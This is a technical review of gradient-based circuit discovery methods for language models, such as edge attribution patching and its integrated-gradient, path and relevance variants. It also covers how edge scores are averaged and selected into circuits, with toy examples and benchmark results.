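Let g_v be the gradient of the metric m with respect to the input of v, computed on the original input. Patching the edge from u to v changes this input by z′_u − z_u, because the input is a sum and only one of its terms changes. A first-order Taylor expansion then gives

m(x, with the edge patched) ≈ m(x) + (z′_u − z_u) · g_v,

where the dot stands for multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The removal effect is m(x) minus the patched metric, so its estimate is

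score of u → v = (z_u − z′_u) · g_v.

The first factor is how much the sender's output differs between the two inputs. The second accounts for all computation from v onwards, which makes the score global. In the three-edge example, the scores are 0 × 5 = 0, 0 × 1 = 0 and 1 × 2 = 2, which match the counterfactual removal effects exactly because that network is linear.

Neel Nanda introduced this approximation, called attribution patching, in 2023. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to every edge of the graph and named the result edge attribution patching, or EAP:

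1. Run the network on the counterfactual and store every component's output.
2. Run it on the original input and store the outputs again.
3. Run one backward pass from the metric, which gives g_v for every component.
4. Compute the score of each edge, average it over the dataset, and keep the edges with the largest absolute scores.

Three passes are enough because each factor depends on only one end of the edge. A small change to the input of v has the same effect whichever edge it comes from, so all the edges into v share one gradient. All the edges out of u share one activation difference. GPT-2 small has 157 senders and 445 receiving inputs, counting queries, keys and values separately. An ordinary backward pass computes all 445 gradients, and each of the 32,491 edge scores is then a product of stored vectors.

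EAP can't use every metric that exact patching can. ACDC measures the KL divergence from the full model. This divergence is never negative and is 0 when nothing is patched, so the unpatched network is at a minimum. The gradient there is 0, so EAP would give every edge a score of 0. Syed and colleagues used task metrics such as the logit difference instead.

EAP was better than ACDC at recovering the edges of circuits that researchers had found by hand for the indirect-object task and for completing a war's end date, while ACDC with KL divergence did better on Python documentation. However, recovering known parts turned out to be a weak test. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) found that the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the components in the hand-found indirect-object circuit had a faithfulness of 0. The equivalent circuit for end dates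 reached 51%.

EAP scores also matched exact patching poorly on the documentation model, where Syed and colleagues found an R² of only 0.27. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.53, from which they concluded that EAP makes effects look about twice as large as they are. But the R² and slope together imply that both sets of scores had almost the same spread, so the low slope mostly reflects scatter rather than a uniform exaggeration. The estimates for some edges were far off. For one edge into a head's keys, patching raised the logit difference slightly, but EAP predicted a much larger rise. When they moved this edge gradually towards its counterfactual value, the metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off.

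### Flat regions and integrated gradients

A gradient can overestimate or underestimate the effect of removing an edge, as two one-edge networks show. Let a be 2 on the original input and 0 on the counterfactual.

With y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a), the output has levelled off at a = 2, which is known as saturation. The gradient there is 0, so EAP gives the edge a score of 0, although patching a from 2 to 0 lowers y from 1 to 0. With y = ReLU(a − 1), the gradient at a = 2 is 1, so EAP gives a score of 2, although the same patch lowers y by only 1.

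The redundancy example, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) with both units at 1, is also flat at the original input. Lowering a slightly changes nothing because b alone keeps y at 1, and the same is true with a and b swapped. Both edges therefore have a gradient and an EAP score of 0. This time the approximation is correct, since the exact effect of removing each edge is also 0. EAP therefore has the same weakness as single removals.

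Integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan and colleagues developed in 2017 to find which parts of an input a prediction depends on, looks at more than one point. It moves all the inputs together along a straight line from the counterfactual to the original and averages the gradient on the way. For an input x_i, the score is

(x_i − x′_i) × average of ∂m/∂x_i at x′ + α(x − x′), for α from 0 to 1.

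In the redundancy example, a and b both equal α on this path, so y = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2α). The gradient with respect to each unit is 1 until α reaches ½ and 0 after that, so it averages ½ over the path. Each edge therefore scores ½, and the two scores add up to the full change in y.

They always add up in this way, a property called completeness. By the chain rule, the metric changes along the path at the rate

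dm/dα = sum over i of (x_i − x′_i) × ∂m/∂x_i.

Integrating the left side from α = 0 to α = 1 gives m(x) − m(x′), and integrating the right side gives the sum of the scores.

| Network | Exact removal effects | EAP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(1 − a), with a from 2 to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ReLU(a − 1), with a from 2 to 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| OR, with a and b from 1 to 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ |
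| AND, with a and b from 1 to 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |

Like Shapley values, integrated gradients give the OR and AND networks the same scores, but the two methods don't agree in general. For y = a²b with both units going from 0 to 1, integrated gradients give a score of ⅔ to a and ⅓ to b, while both have a Shapley value of ½. The methods can differ because completeness only requires the scores to sum to the total change in y, which is 1 here.

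#### EAP-IG

Hanna and colleagues combined the two methods as EAP-IG. The activation difference stays the same, but an average over K blended inputs replaces the single gradient:

score of u → v = (z_u − z′_u) · (1/K) × sum over k = 1, …, K of g_v at x′ + (k/K)(x − x′).

Here x and x′ are the token embeddings, the vectors that represent the words at the network's input. Unlike the words themselves, embeddings can be blended, so an input can be halfway between "John" and "Bob". Each step needs a forward and backward pass, so with K = 5 the method takes about five times as long as EAP. EAP-IG also works with KL divergence, because the blended inputs are away from the minimum.

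Five steps give only a rough average. In the OR network, the steps fall at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, where the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so each edge scores 0.4 and the total is 0.8 instead of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend 20 to 300 steps. But Hanna and colleagues tried between 2 and 50 steps on three tasks and found similar faithfulness for every step count above 2, so an accurate integral seems to matter little for choosing edges.

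They compared EAP, EAP-IG and exact patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. Besides the indirect object and war dates tasks, these covered gender stereotypes about professions, the countries of given capitals, subject-verb agreement, and the categories of given words (such as "gems" for "diamonds"). They built circuits of 30 to 2,000 edges by starting at the output and repeatedly adding the highest-scoring edge that led into a component already in the circuit.

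EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on every task. The gap was about 0.1 for war dates at small circuit sizes and at least 0.2 for capitals. On verb agreement, EAP's circuits had zero faithfulness below 1,000 edges. EAP had failed to select the edge from the input to the first MLP layer, which the behaviour depends on, and at 100 and 200 edges the selected edges formed no path from input to output. On the indirect-object task, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while exact patching with the logit difference quickly passed 0.8.

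Much more accurate estimates of removal effects do not explain EAP-IG's advantage over EAP. Its scores correlated more strongly with the exact ones, above 0.8 on every task, but its errors were typically about as large as EAP's. EAP's ranking of all the edges was closer to the exact ranking, and EAP-IG's was closer only among roughly the top 50, where mistakes matter most.

#### Interpolating inputs or activations

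EAP-IG blends the embeddings and lets the rest of the network recompute. Activations deeper in the network therefore don't move in a straight line, which breaks completeness for the edges between them. Take a chain in which h = s² and y = h², with s going from 0 to 1. On the path s = α, the activation h equals α² and the gradient of y with respect to h is 2α². Its average is ⅔, so the edge from h to y scores ⅔ although it carries the entire change of 1. The edge from s to h correctly scores 1. In a transformer, completeness likewise holds for the edges that leave the input, provided there are enough steps, but not for those further in. (Conductance, a related score, multiplies each gradient by the amount h actually moves at that step, and gives 1 here.)

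The alternative is to blend the activations themselves. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2024) keep the original input and move one layer's outputs from their counterfactual to their original values, while later layers recompute. In the chain, h now moves in a straight line and its edge scores 1. However, each layer needs its own set of runs, because blending an early layer changes the inputs to later ones. With five steps for each of its 12 attention layers, its 12 MLP layers and its input, GPT-2 small needs 125 forward and backward passes instead of 5.

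Blending one layer at a time also handles redundancy differently from blending the inputs. If a and b in the OR network are outputs of the same layer, they move together and score ½ each. If they come from different layers, b stays at 1 while a moves, so the gradient remains 0 and both again score 0. Blending the inputs still gives ½ each in that case if both activations grow in step with the input. But it produces embeddings unlike any the network saw in training. Syed and colleagues suspected that such mixtures caused the worst errors in their comparison, all of which involved edges from the embeddings.

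Hanna and colleagues found that the two versions did about equally well on the same six tasks. A third version, which blends every component's output at once to reduce the number of runs, did worse than EAP-IG on every task except the indirect object one. They also tried averaging the gradients on the original and the counterfactual. This method needs only two backward passes and gives each edge in the OR network a score of ½. EAP-IG was clearly better than this average only on verb agreement.

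### Choosing another path

Averaging gradients helps less if much of the path is flat. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, followed one edge on the indirect-object task and found gradients near 0 over the first and last fifths of EAP-IG's path. Those steps pull the average down without adding information about the edge. EAP-GP therefore lets the model determine the path. It starts at the original activation and repeatedly moves in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to its output on the counterfactual:

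next point = current point − g / ‖g‖,

where g is the gradient of the squared distance between the two outputs. The score is again the activation difference times the average gradient of the metric, now taken over the points on this path.

EAP-GP loses completeness, the guarantee that justified integrated gradients. On a curved path, completeness requires multiplying each gradient by the step taken at that point, but EAP-GP multiplies the average gradient by the straight-line difference. The path is also not guaranteed to end at the counterfactual. In addition, the method cannot leave a completely flat region. At the original input of the OR network, g is 0, so the first step has no direction. The method needs a gradient that is small but not zero, which the smoother functions in GPT-2 usually provide.

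Whether it works therefore has to be tested. Zhang and colleagues tested it on the six tasks above, using five steps. The faithfulness results below are with 97.5% of GPT-2 small's edges removed, which leaves about 810.

| Task | EAP | EAP-IG | EAP-GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 56.9% | 62.5% | 80.1% |
| Verb agreement | 75.9% | 84.6% | 96.1% |
| Word categories | 45.6% | 55.6% | 67.2% |
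| Capitals | 60.5% | 91.6% | 93.7% |
| Gender stereotypes | 90.1% | 91.0% | 91.1% |
| War dates | 96.4% | 99.5% | 99.0% |

For war dates, another table in the paper reports 97.6% for EAP-IG and 99.8% for EAP-GP at the same size, which reverses their order. The large gain on the indirect-object task also depends on circuit size. With 98.1% of edges removed, both methods scored about 65%, and with 99% removed, EAP-IG was slightly ahead. The gains on verb agreement and word categories held at every size in the GPT-2 small results.

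EAP-GP's advantage was often smaller in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. With about 97.6% of the model's edges removed, EAP-GP scored 83.0% on the indirect-object task, compared with 81.3% for EAP-IG and 82.3% for plain EAP. EAP-GP is also much slower, because it needs another forward and backward pass to find each new point on the path. Scoring the indirect-object task on GPT-2 small took 13 seconds with EAP, 50 with EAP-IG and 233 with EAP-GP.

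### Correcting the backward pass

Another approach keeps the single backward pass but changes the rules for computing it. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) introduces Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), which modifies the gradient at three transformer operations whose inputs interact.

The first is the softmax in attention. A head computes a score for every earlier token, and the softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose two tokens have weights of nearly 0.5 each and carry the same information. Lowering one token's score moves its weight to the other, and the head's output barely changes. This is the OR network again, inside a single head. If s_j is the weight on token j and G_j the gradient of the metric with respect to that weight, then the gradient with respect to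 the token's score is

s_j × sum over k ≠ j of s_k × (G_j − G_k).

When all the tokens with substantial weights have the same G, those terms are 0 and the gradient is close to 0. The queries and keys that directed the head to these tokens then receive almost no credit.

GIM recomputes the softmax at a temperature of 2 during the backward pass, which makes the attention weights more even. With weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and G values of 1, 1 and 0, the ordinary gradient for the first token is 0.49 × 0.02 × 1, or about 0.01. At a temperature of 2, the weights become 0.454, 0.454 and 0.092, and the same calculation gives 0.042 (half that if we also divide by the temperature). The third token now has enough weight for the gradient to reflect what would happen if attention moved away from both of the other tokens.

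The second operation is normalisation. Removing one component shrinks the stream, and normalisation then scales up what remains, which hides part of the removal's effect. GIM treats the scaling factor as a constant, as Arora and colleagues' relevance rules do. The third change is the half rule at multiplications, which is exact if both factors are proportional to the same input. For example, if an input of 3 becomes a query of 12 and a key of 15, setting it to 0 lowers their product by 180. The ordinary gradient gives an estimate of 360, which the half rule reduces to 180.

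When the graph has separate query and key edges, however, patching one edge changes only one factor, so GIM estimates half the true effect. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the correction is too coarse when a component contributes more to one side than the other.

They first checked that this kind of redundancy occurs in practice. Across seven models and six datasets, they found it on every input, with an average of 65 to 1,200 cases per input depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, ablating the two largest attention scores together had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of ablating each one alone.

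On the circuit benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, with four models of up to 8 billion parameters, GIM had an average CPR of 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for EAP. CPR averages faithfulness over circuit sizes, so a value of 2 means the circuits typically produce about twice the full model's logit difference. GIM is thus good at separating edges that help the right answer from edges that oppose it. On CMD, which measures how closely circuits match the full model, GIM did only about as well as EAP-IG.

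The softmax correction, the method's main new idea, seems to contribute least. Edin and colleagues removed each change in turn, using a task that takes less compute, in which the method ranks input tokens instead of edges. The score is how much the output fell after they ablated the top-ranked tokens, so higher is better. On yes-or-no questions with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the full method scored 0.59. The score fell to 0.53 without the softmax correction, 0.37 without the constant normalisation and 0.09 without halving.

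### Relevance patching

Relevance patching, or RelP, takes the relevance rules that Arora and colleagues use and applies them to EAP's formula:

score = (original activation − counterfactual activation) × gradient under the relevance rules.

The neurons in Llama models use the function SiLU(x) = x × σ(x), where σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. At x = 1, the function's value is 0.73 but its gradient is 0.93, so multiplying input by gradient overestimates the effect of setting x to 0. RelP holds σ(x) constant at 0.73, which gives the exact effect. This replaces the tangent at x with the straight line from 0 to x. With a counterfactual of x = −1, RelP is no longer exact but is still closer than the ordinary gradient. The true change is 1, RelP's estimate is 1.46 and the gradient's is 1.86.

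The rules don't help with redundancy. In the OR network, the ReLU is closed on the original input, and a rule that holds it closed gives both edges a score of 0. RelP also holds attention weights constant, so it sends no credit through the softmax, whereas GIM sends more than usual.

Arora and colleagues tested RelP on individual MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, using four kinds of sentence that require subject-verb agreement. For each kind, they scored neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and evaluated the circuits on 40 others, replacing everything outside the circuit with its mean. About 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed almost all of the behaviour. RelP did better than integrated gradients in nearly every setting, with one backward pass instead of ten. It also needed fewer neurons when they scored against a baseline of 0, without any counterfactual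 sentences.

To rank the connections between neurons, they use

edge score = (relevance of s for t / activation of t) × relevance of t for the output,

which is the share of t's own score that it owes to s. The best version counts only the direct connection from s to t and leaves out paths through other MLP layers. It reached over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges.

That number is hard to compare with the sizes of the circuits above. GPT-2 small has only a third as many edges in total when the units are whole heads and MLP layers. Arora and colleagues also considered only edges among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, so the experiment tests how well RelP ranks connections between neurons that already look important. The paper describes 100,000 edges as 10% of the candidates, but 1,000 neurons have about 500,000 pairs, which would make it 20%.

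### Gradients shared by paraphrases

All the methods described so far multiply a gradient by an activation difference, except RelP when it uses a baseline of 0. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ranks components by gradients alone. Its method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, looks for gradient directions that persist when a prompt is reworded, on the assumption that these reflect the task and not the wording.

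It uses the gradient of the task's loss with respect to the model's weights. In GPT-2 small this covers 168 units: the value and output matrices of each of the 144 heads, taken together, and the two matrices of each MLP layer. The procedure is:

1. For each example, average the gradient over several paraphrases.
2. Group the units into blocks, with one attention block and one MLP block per layer.
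3. In each block, apply a singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in which the gradients of the different examples lie. Keep enough directions to account for 95% of the gradients' squared size.
4. Measure the block's consistency by scaling each example's gradient to length 1 and taking the length of their mean. Two identical gradients give 1, two at right angles give 0.71, and two opposite ones give 0.
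5. Score each unit as its block's consistency times the unit's share of the directions from step 3, divided by its number of weights.

Ranking without counterfactuals is an advantage, but the score no longer estimates the effect of removal. Both factors discard the size of the gradients, so shrinking every gradient in a block by a factor of 1,000 would leave its units' scores unchanged. A block with a tiny but consistent influence can therefore outrank one that the task depends on. The score also changes under the rescaling of attention heads described earlier. That rescaling leaves the function the same but changes the gradients of both matrices, which changes the head's share of the block.

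The paper reports that the method matches or exceeds EAP and its variants on twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. The test corrupts the highest-ranked units first and records how quickly the metric changes, so it checks whether those units are necessary but not whether they can produce the behaviour without the rest. The test needs corrupted inputs, although the ranking doesn't. For the indirect-object task, the paper reports that all the heads in the top ten belonged to the known circuit (a precision of 1.0). It also compares the directions across tasks and finds that many tasks share the early attention layers, while later layers contain units specific to a few related tasks.

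### Errors that exact estimates would keep

Even a method that computed every single-edge removal effect exactly would score both edges of the OR network 0, which is worse for finding a circuit than the ½ that integrated gradients give. Approximating removal effects more accurately is therefore a separate aim from finding better circuits. Hanna and colleagues' experiments support this distinction. Exact patching was clearly best on the indirect-object task, but on word categories neither version of it produced a circuit as faithful as the one from EAP-IG with KL divergence.

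Edin and colleagues include exact patching in their comparison for three combinations of model and task. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, exact patching had a CPR of 2.30, slightly higher than GIM's 2.24. In a small Qwen model, GIM scored higher than exact patching on both the same task (2.02 against 1.21) and multiple-choice questions (2.47 against 0.85). EAP-IG, which approximates exact patching, also scored higher than exact patching on these two Qwen tasks, with 1.63 and 1.16.

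Part of the reason is that single removal effects describe the intact network, not the small circuit that remains. Recomputing the scores as edges are removed would help but would require more runs. A two-stage search like the one by Gu and colleagues is a compromise that needs fewer. Syed and colleagues ran ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept for the documentation task and recovered the known circuit better than with EAP alone. However, the second stage cannot recover a backup component that EAP discards in the first.

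## From scores on single inputs to a circuit for a dataset

Researchers can score each edge on one pair of inputs by removing the edge or by using a gradient. To find a circuit for a task, they usually average these scores over a dataset, but positive and negative scores can cancel. If an edge raises the metric by 1 on half the inputs and lowers it by 1 on the other half, its average score is 0, the same as for an edge that does nothing.

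### Three kinds of average

Suppose three edges have the following scores on four inputs.

| Edge | Scores | Signed mean | Absolute value of the mean | Mean absolute score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b | −0.6 on all four | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| c | 0.4 on all four | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Each kind of average ranks a different edge first. The signed mean is highest for c, which raises the metric the most on average. The absolute value of the mean is highest for b, because removing b would change the average metric the most, whether up or down. The mean absolute score measures how much an edge matters on a typical input, and is highest for a.

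Circuit discovery mostly uses the absolute value of the mean score. Wu and colleagues point out that averaging an edge's gradient scores over a dataset gives the same result as scoring the average metric once, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. A score of 0 for edge a is correct as a measure of its effect on the average metric, since removing the edge raises or lowers the metric by 1 on every input but leaves the average unchanged.

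The mean absolute score would keep a, but also noise. If an edge has no effect and its estimates are off by 0.5 in random directions, its mean absolute score is 0.5 however many inputs we use, while its signed mean shrinks towards 0. Single-input scores do seem to be noisy. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) compared circuits of 1,000 edges in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. Circuits built from one sentence's scores recovered, on average, less than half of the model's performance on that sentence. A circuit built from averaged scores recovered about 65% of the model's performance over the whole dataset, although errors in opposite directions can cancel in such a total.

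Researchers also have to average faithfulness across input pairs. They can average the faithfulness scores of the individual pairs or divide the circuit's total change by the model's total change, and the results can differ greatly. Suppose the full model's metric changes by 3 between the two inputs of one pair and by 0.05 between those of another, and the circuit's change is 0.3 too small both times. Faithfulness is 0.9 on the first pair and −5 on the second, which averages to −2.05. Dividing the totals gives 0.80.

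Wu and colleagues recommend the ratio of totals because they found that extreme values on single inputs mostly come from dividing by a small number. On one verb-agreement sentence, faithfulness was about 20 away from its ideal value of 1, even though they had searched for a circuit on that sentence alone. Such values were most common where the full model's behaviour was weak, but the gap between circuit and model before dividing tended to be larger where the behaviour was strong. However, errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the ratio of totals. If the circuit's change were 0.3 too small on the first pair and 0.3 too large on the second, the ratio would still be 1.

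### How much the ranking changes with the data

Besides this variation between inputs, Wu and colleagues study two ways in which the circuit itself can change. It can change when researchers draw new examples from the same distribution, and when they rephrase the prompts. To make circuits more stable under new examples, they replace the score in EAP-IG with conductance and call the result CEAP. For one entry a of the vector that an edge carries, conductance is

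sum over k = 0, …, K − 1 of g_k × (a_(k+1) − a_k),

where a_k is the activation after k of the K steps from the counterfactual input to the original, and g_k is the gradient of the metric with respect to a at that point. The edge's score is the sum over all its entries. EAP-IG gives every gradient the same weight, while conductance weights each one by how far the activation moves during that step.

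The difference can change the ranking. Wu and colleagues construct an example in which the output is the sum of two separate branches and the input moves from 0 to 3:

| Input | a moves by | Gradient for a | b moves by | Gradient for b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | ⅓ | 1 | 1 | ⅓ |
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ⅓ |
| 2 to 3 | ⅓ | 1 | 1 | ⅓ |

The conductance of a is ⅓ + 0 + ⅓ = ⅔, and that of b is 1. These are also the exact effects of patching each branch. Integrated gradients multiply a's total movement of 5/3 by its average gradient of ⅔, which gives 1.11, so a wrongly outranks b, which still scores 1. (The paper gives both of these scores as three times larger, which doesn't affect their order.)

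Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always gives the right order when the output is a sum of separate branches, because the gradients times the movements then add up to each branch's own change. The proof doesn't cover parts that interact. In the OR network, conductance gives each edge ½, as integrated gradients do, although removing either one alone has no effect.

The CEAP paper tested stability on four models and three tasks. For each task, it drew four samples of 1,000 from about 10,000 examples, found a circuit on each sample, and compared the circuits in pairs by Jaccard overlap, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. CEAP's overlap was higher than or about equal to EAP-IG's. The paper shows this as curves for each prompt template and circuit size, but gives no overall figure for how much of the variance CEAP removes. Both methods used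 200 steps, so EAP-IG wasn't at a disadvantage from averaging over too few steps.

More stable circuits were not consistently more faithful. CEAP needed fewer edges than EAP-IG for nearly all verb-agreement templates in GPT-2 XL, but the results for indirect objects and end dates were inconclusive. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because patching the excluded edges moves the activations away from the path on which the method computed its scores.

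#### Dropping edges with unstable signs

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, leave the EAP-IG scores unchanged and try to filter out unreliable ones. They resample the dataset ten times with replacement and average each edge's scores within each resample. The sign of this average changed between resamples for 9.1% of edges on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, and for 6.5% on multiple-choice questions in a small Qwen model.

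The filter computes an interval for each edge,

mean ± 1.96 × standard deviation / √10,

over the ten averages, and keeps the edge only if the whole interval is beyond a fixed threshold on one side of zero. This is less strict than the usual 95% interval. The standard deviation between resamples already estimates the uncertainty of a dataset average, so dividing by √10 makes the interval about three times too narrow, and more resamples would narrow it further.

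An unstable sign can mean that an edge does nothing, but edge a in the first example would also have an unstable sign. Its average would be slightly above 0 in some resamples and slightly below in others, so the filter would probably discard it despite its large effect on every input. The results are consistent with some loss of this kind. On validation data, filtering improved CPR in all six combinations of model and task, so it is good at finding edges that help the model give the right answer. But it worsened CMD, the distance from the full model's behaviour, in four of the six. For the Qwen model on indirect objects, CPR rose from 2.26 to 2.62, while CMD rose from 0.025 to 0.285.

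### Selecting edges that connect

The n highest-scoring edges may not form a connected circuit, because a component can receive its input through one high-scoring edge and pass its effect on through many low-scoring ones. The selection then includes the edge into the component but none of the edges out of it.

Consider a linear network in which the input s, which goes from 0 to 1, feeds two components. A sends 1 directly to the output y and another 1 through each of five other components. B sends 2 directly and 1 through another component. The full output is therefore 9, and the exact removal effects are 6 for s → A, 3 for s → B, 2 for B → y and 1 for A → y. With a budget of two edges, three selection methods give three different circuits:

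| Selection method | Edges kept | Total score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top two | s → A, s → B | 9 | 0 |
| Greedy, from the output | B → y, s → B | 5 | 2 |
| Highest total that connects | s → A, A → y | 7 | 1 |

Greedy construction, which the EAP-IG experiments used, adds edges backwards from the output and can use up its edge budget before every branch reaches the input. In one experiment by Wu and colleagues, pruning the incomplete branches reduced two circuits with a target of 826 edges to 712 and 754. Greedy construction also considers only edges into nodes already in the circuit, so it can't consider s → A, the highest-scoring edge in the network, until it has added A.

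Nikankin and colleagues replace this procedure with an integer linear program, which chooses all the edges together. Each edge has a variable x that is 1 if the circuit keeps it and 0 otherwise. The program maximises the sum of score × x under these conditions:

- The circuit has at most k edges.
- It contains the input and the output.
- Keeping an edge means keeping the components at both ends.
- Every component it keeps has at least one edge in, except the input, and at least one edge out, except the output.

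Because the graph has no loops, following the edges backwards from any component eventually leads to the input, and following them forwards leads to the output. Every component is therefore on a complete path.

The program found circuits with much higher total scores than greedy construction did, but they weren't much more faithful. On its own, it lowered CPR in four of the six validation settings. Nikankin and colleagues take this as a sign that the scores are inaccurate. The example above suggests another reason, because its scores are exact and the higher total still gives the lower output. Adding up the scores along a path counts the same effect once per edge, but how much of that effect gets through the path depends on its weakest connection.

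They also found that ranking by absolute value can select too many edges that lower the right answer's score. To fix this, they fill a fixed share of the circuit with the highest positive scores first, then choose the rest by absolute value. The best share depends on the model and task. Combined with the integer program, this method improved CMD in four of six test settings, but mostly by very little. On indirect objects in GPT-2 small, for example, CMD fell from 0.0308 to 0.0294. The integer program also becomes slow on large graphs.

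### One dataset, several mechanisms

Averaging scores assumes that the model processes all the examples in similar ways. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested what happens when this is false in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They combined equal numbers of addition problems and entity-binding prompts, which list the contents of several boxes and ask about one of them. They then ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and kept the top 5% of edges.

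| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixture is mostly the addition and entity-binding circuits combined, though its faithfulness on both tasks would, by itself, suggest a single mechanism. Of its edges, 15% were also in the addition circuit only, 55% in the entity-binding circuit only, 28% in both, and 2% in neither.

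The same can happen within one task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the grammar, the number of people or the kind of names, and found a circuit for each variant from 600 prompts. They tested each circuit on 200 prompts from another variant. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit was less faithful on those prompts than the other variant's own circuit, by more than sampling noise could explain.

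| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

About three-quarters of the pairs come from entity binding, so the totals mostly reflect that task. A one-way transfer is also weak evidence of separate mechanisms, because the more general circuit may contain the other. Still, some drops in faithfulness were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first item in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

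Overlap predicted poorly whether circuits would transfer. The median Jaccard overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that didn't transfer in either direction. Even at 0.45, two circuits of equal size share 62% of their edges.

Wu and colleagues found a sharper division by building a separate circuit for each sentence. For verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two groups according to the sentence's template. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but shared almost nothing across groups. In one case, they applied the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" to "The teachers the parent" and measured the probability of verbs in the right form minus that of verbs in the wrong form. The difference was 0.12 in the full model and 0.07 with the second sentence's own circuit, but −0.22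 with the first sentence's circuit, which favoured the wrong form.

They also checked whether sparse models, which are trained with most of their weights at zero, use the same circuit for more templates. For closing quotation marks in computer code, the average overlap between templates was 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in the ordinary model with the closest test loss. On a second coding task, it was 0.39 in both. Sparsity didn't increase the overlap on either task, though all these figures are far above the 0.03 or so expected from random circuits of that size.

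#### Grouping the inputs first

Rai and colleagues propose grouping similar examples before averaging. For each example, they record which edges make up 99% of the total absolute score and compress this record to 20 numbers. They then group the examples with a standard clustering algorithm and use an existing method to find a circuit for each group.

On mixtures of different tasks, every group contained examples from only one task. But the algorithm divided two tasks with three variants each into seven groups, so the number of groups doesn't show how many mechanisms there are. Within single tasks, Rai and colleagues set the number of groups to the known number of variants. For the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred, the grouping mostly separated the variants, and in four of those pairs the resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants. Random groups showed a boundary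 in two of the seven. For the other pairs, the grouping wasn't consistently better than random, so it seems to detect only the largest differences.

### Circuits for single queries

If examples differ this much, we could instead look for a separate circuit for every query. Averaging no longer reduces the noise, so Wu and Barez use paraphrases in another way:

1. Write nine paraphrases of the query. For the indirect-object task, they use nine other sentences from the dataset.
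2. Compute EAP-IG scores separately for the original and each paraphrase.
3. Build a circuit of the same size from each set of scores.
4. Test all ten circuits on the original query and keep the best.

They measure success by

1 − |m_full − m_circuit| / |m_full − m_ablated|,

with negative values set to 0. Unlike ordinary faithfulness, this penalises a circuit for exceeding the full model's metric as much as for falling short.

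On multiple-choice questions from the knowledge benchmark MMLU, circuits with 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, scored about 0.6 on average. Circuits built from the original query's edge scores alone needed about 200,000 edges to do as well. Averaging edge scores over the query and its paraphrases was no better than using the query alone, possibly because averaging gives less weight to edges needed only for the original wording.

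Choosing the best of ten circuits and reporting its result on the same query favours lucky matches, since each circuit has to reproduce only one number. Some evidence suggests that more than luck is involved. For one indirect-object sentence, Wu and Barez compared 500-edge circuits from the sentence and its paraphrases with a 500-edge circuit for the whole dataset. All of these circuits shared 66 edges, whereas random circuits of this size would almost certainly share none. Another 23 edges were in every circuit except the one from the original sentence's scores.

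### Units that recur and units that are specific

Edges that appear in every circuit might perform the task, or they might do something that the model needs for any text. Li and Subramani tested this for heads, MLP layers and neurons on six tasks and five models. For each task, they set all the units in its shared set (those in at least half of the single-input circuits) to zero and measured accuracy. They then calculated

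specificity gap = accuracy drop from removing the task's own circuit − average drop from removing the other five tasks' circuits.

With EAP-IG scores, the gap was only 0.7 percentage points for circuits of heads and MLP layers, but 29.4 points for circuits of neurons. With relevance patching, the gaps were 5.4 and 26.8 points. So heads and MLP layers mostly recur from one input to the next but are hardly specific to the task, while neurons recur less and are more specific to it. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers.

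Edges may be more task-specific than the components they join, because a model can use the same component for two tasks through different connections. Hanna and colleagues compared edge circuits for ten language tasks in five models and found a median overlap of 0.11. Li and Subramani used EAP-IG to find component circuits for different tasks and reported an overlap of 0.56, but the two studies also differed in their tasks and circuit sizes.

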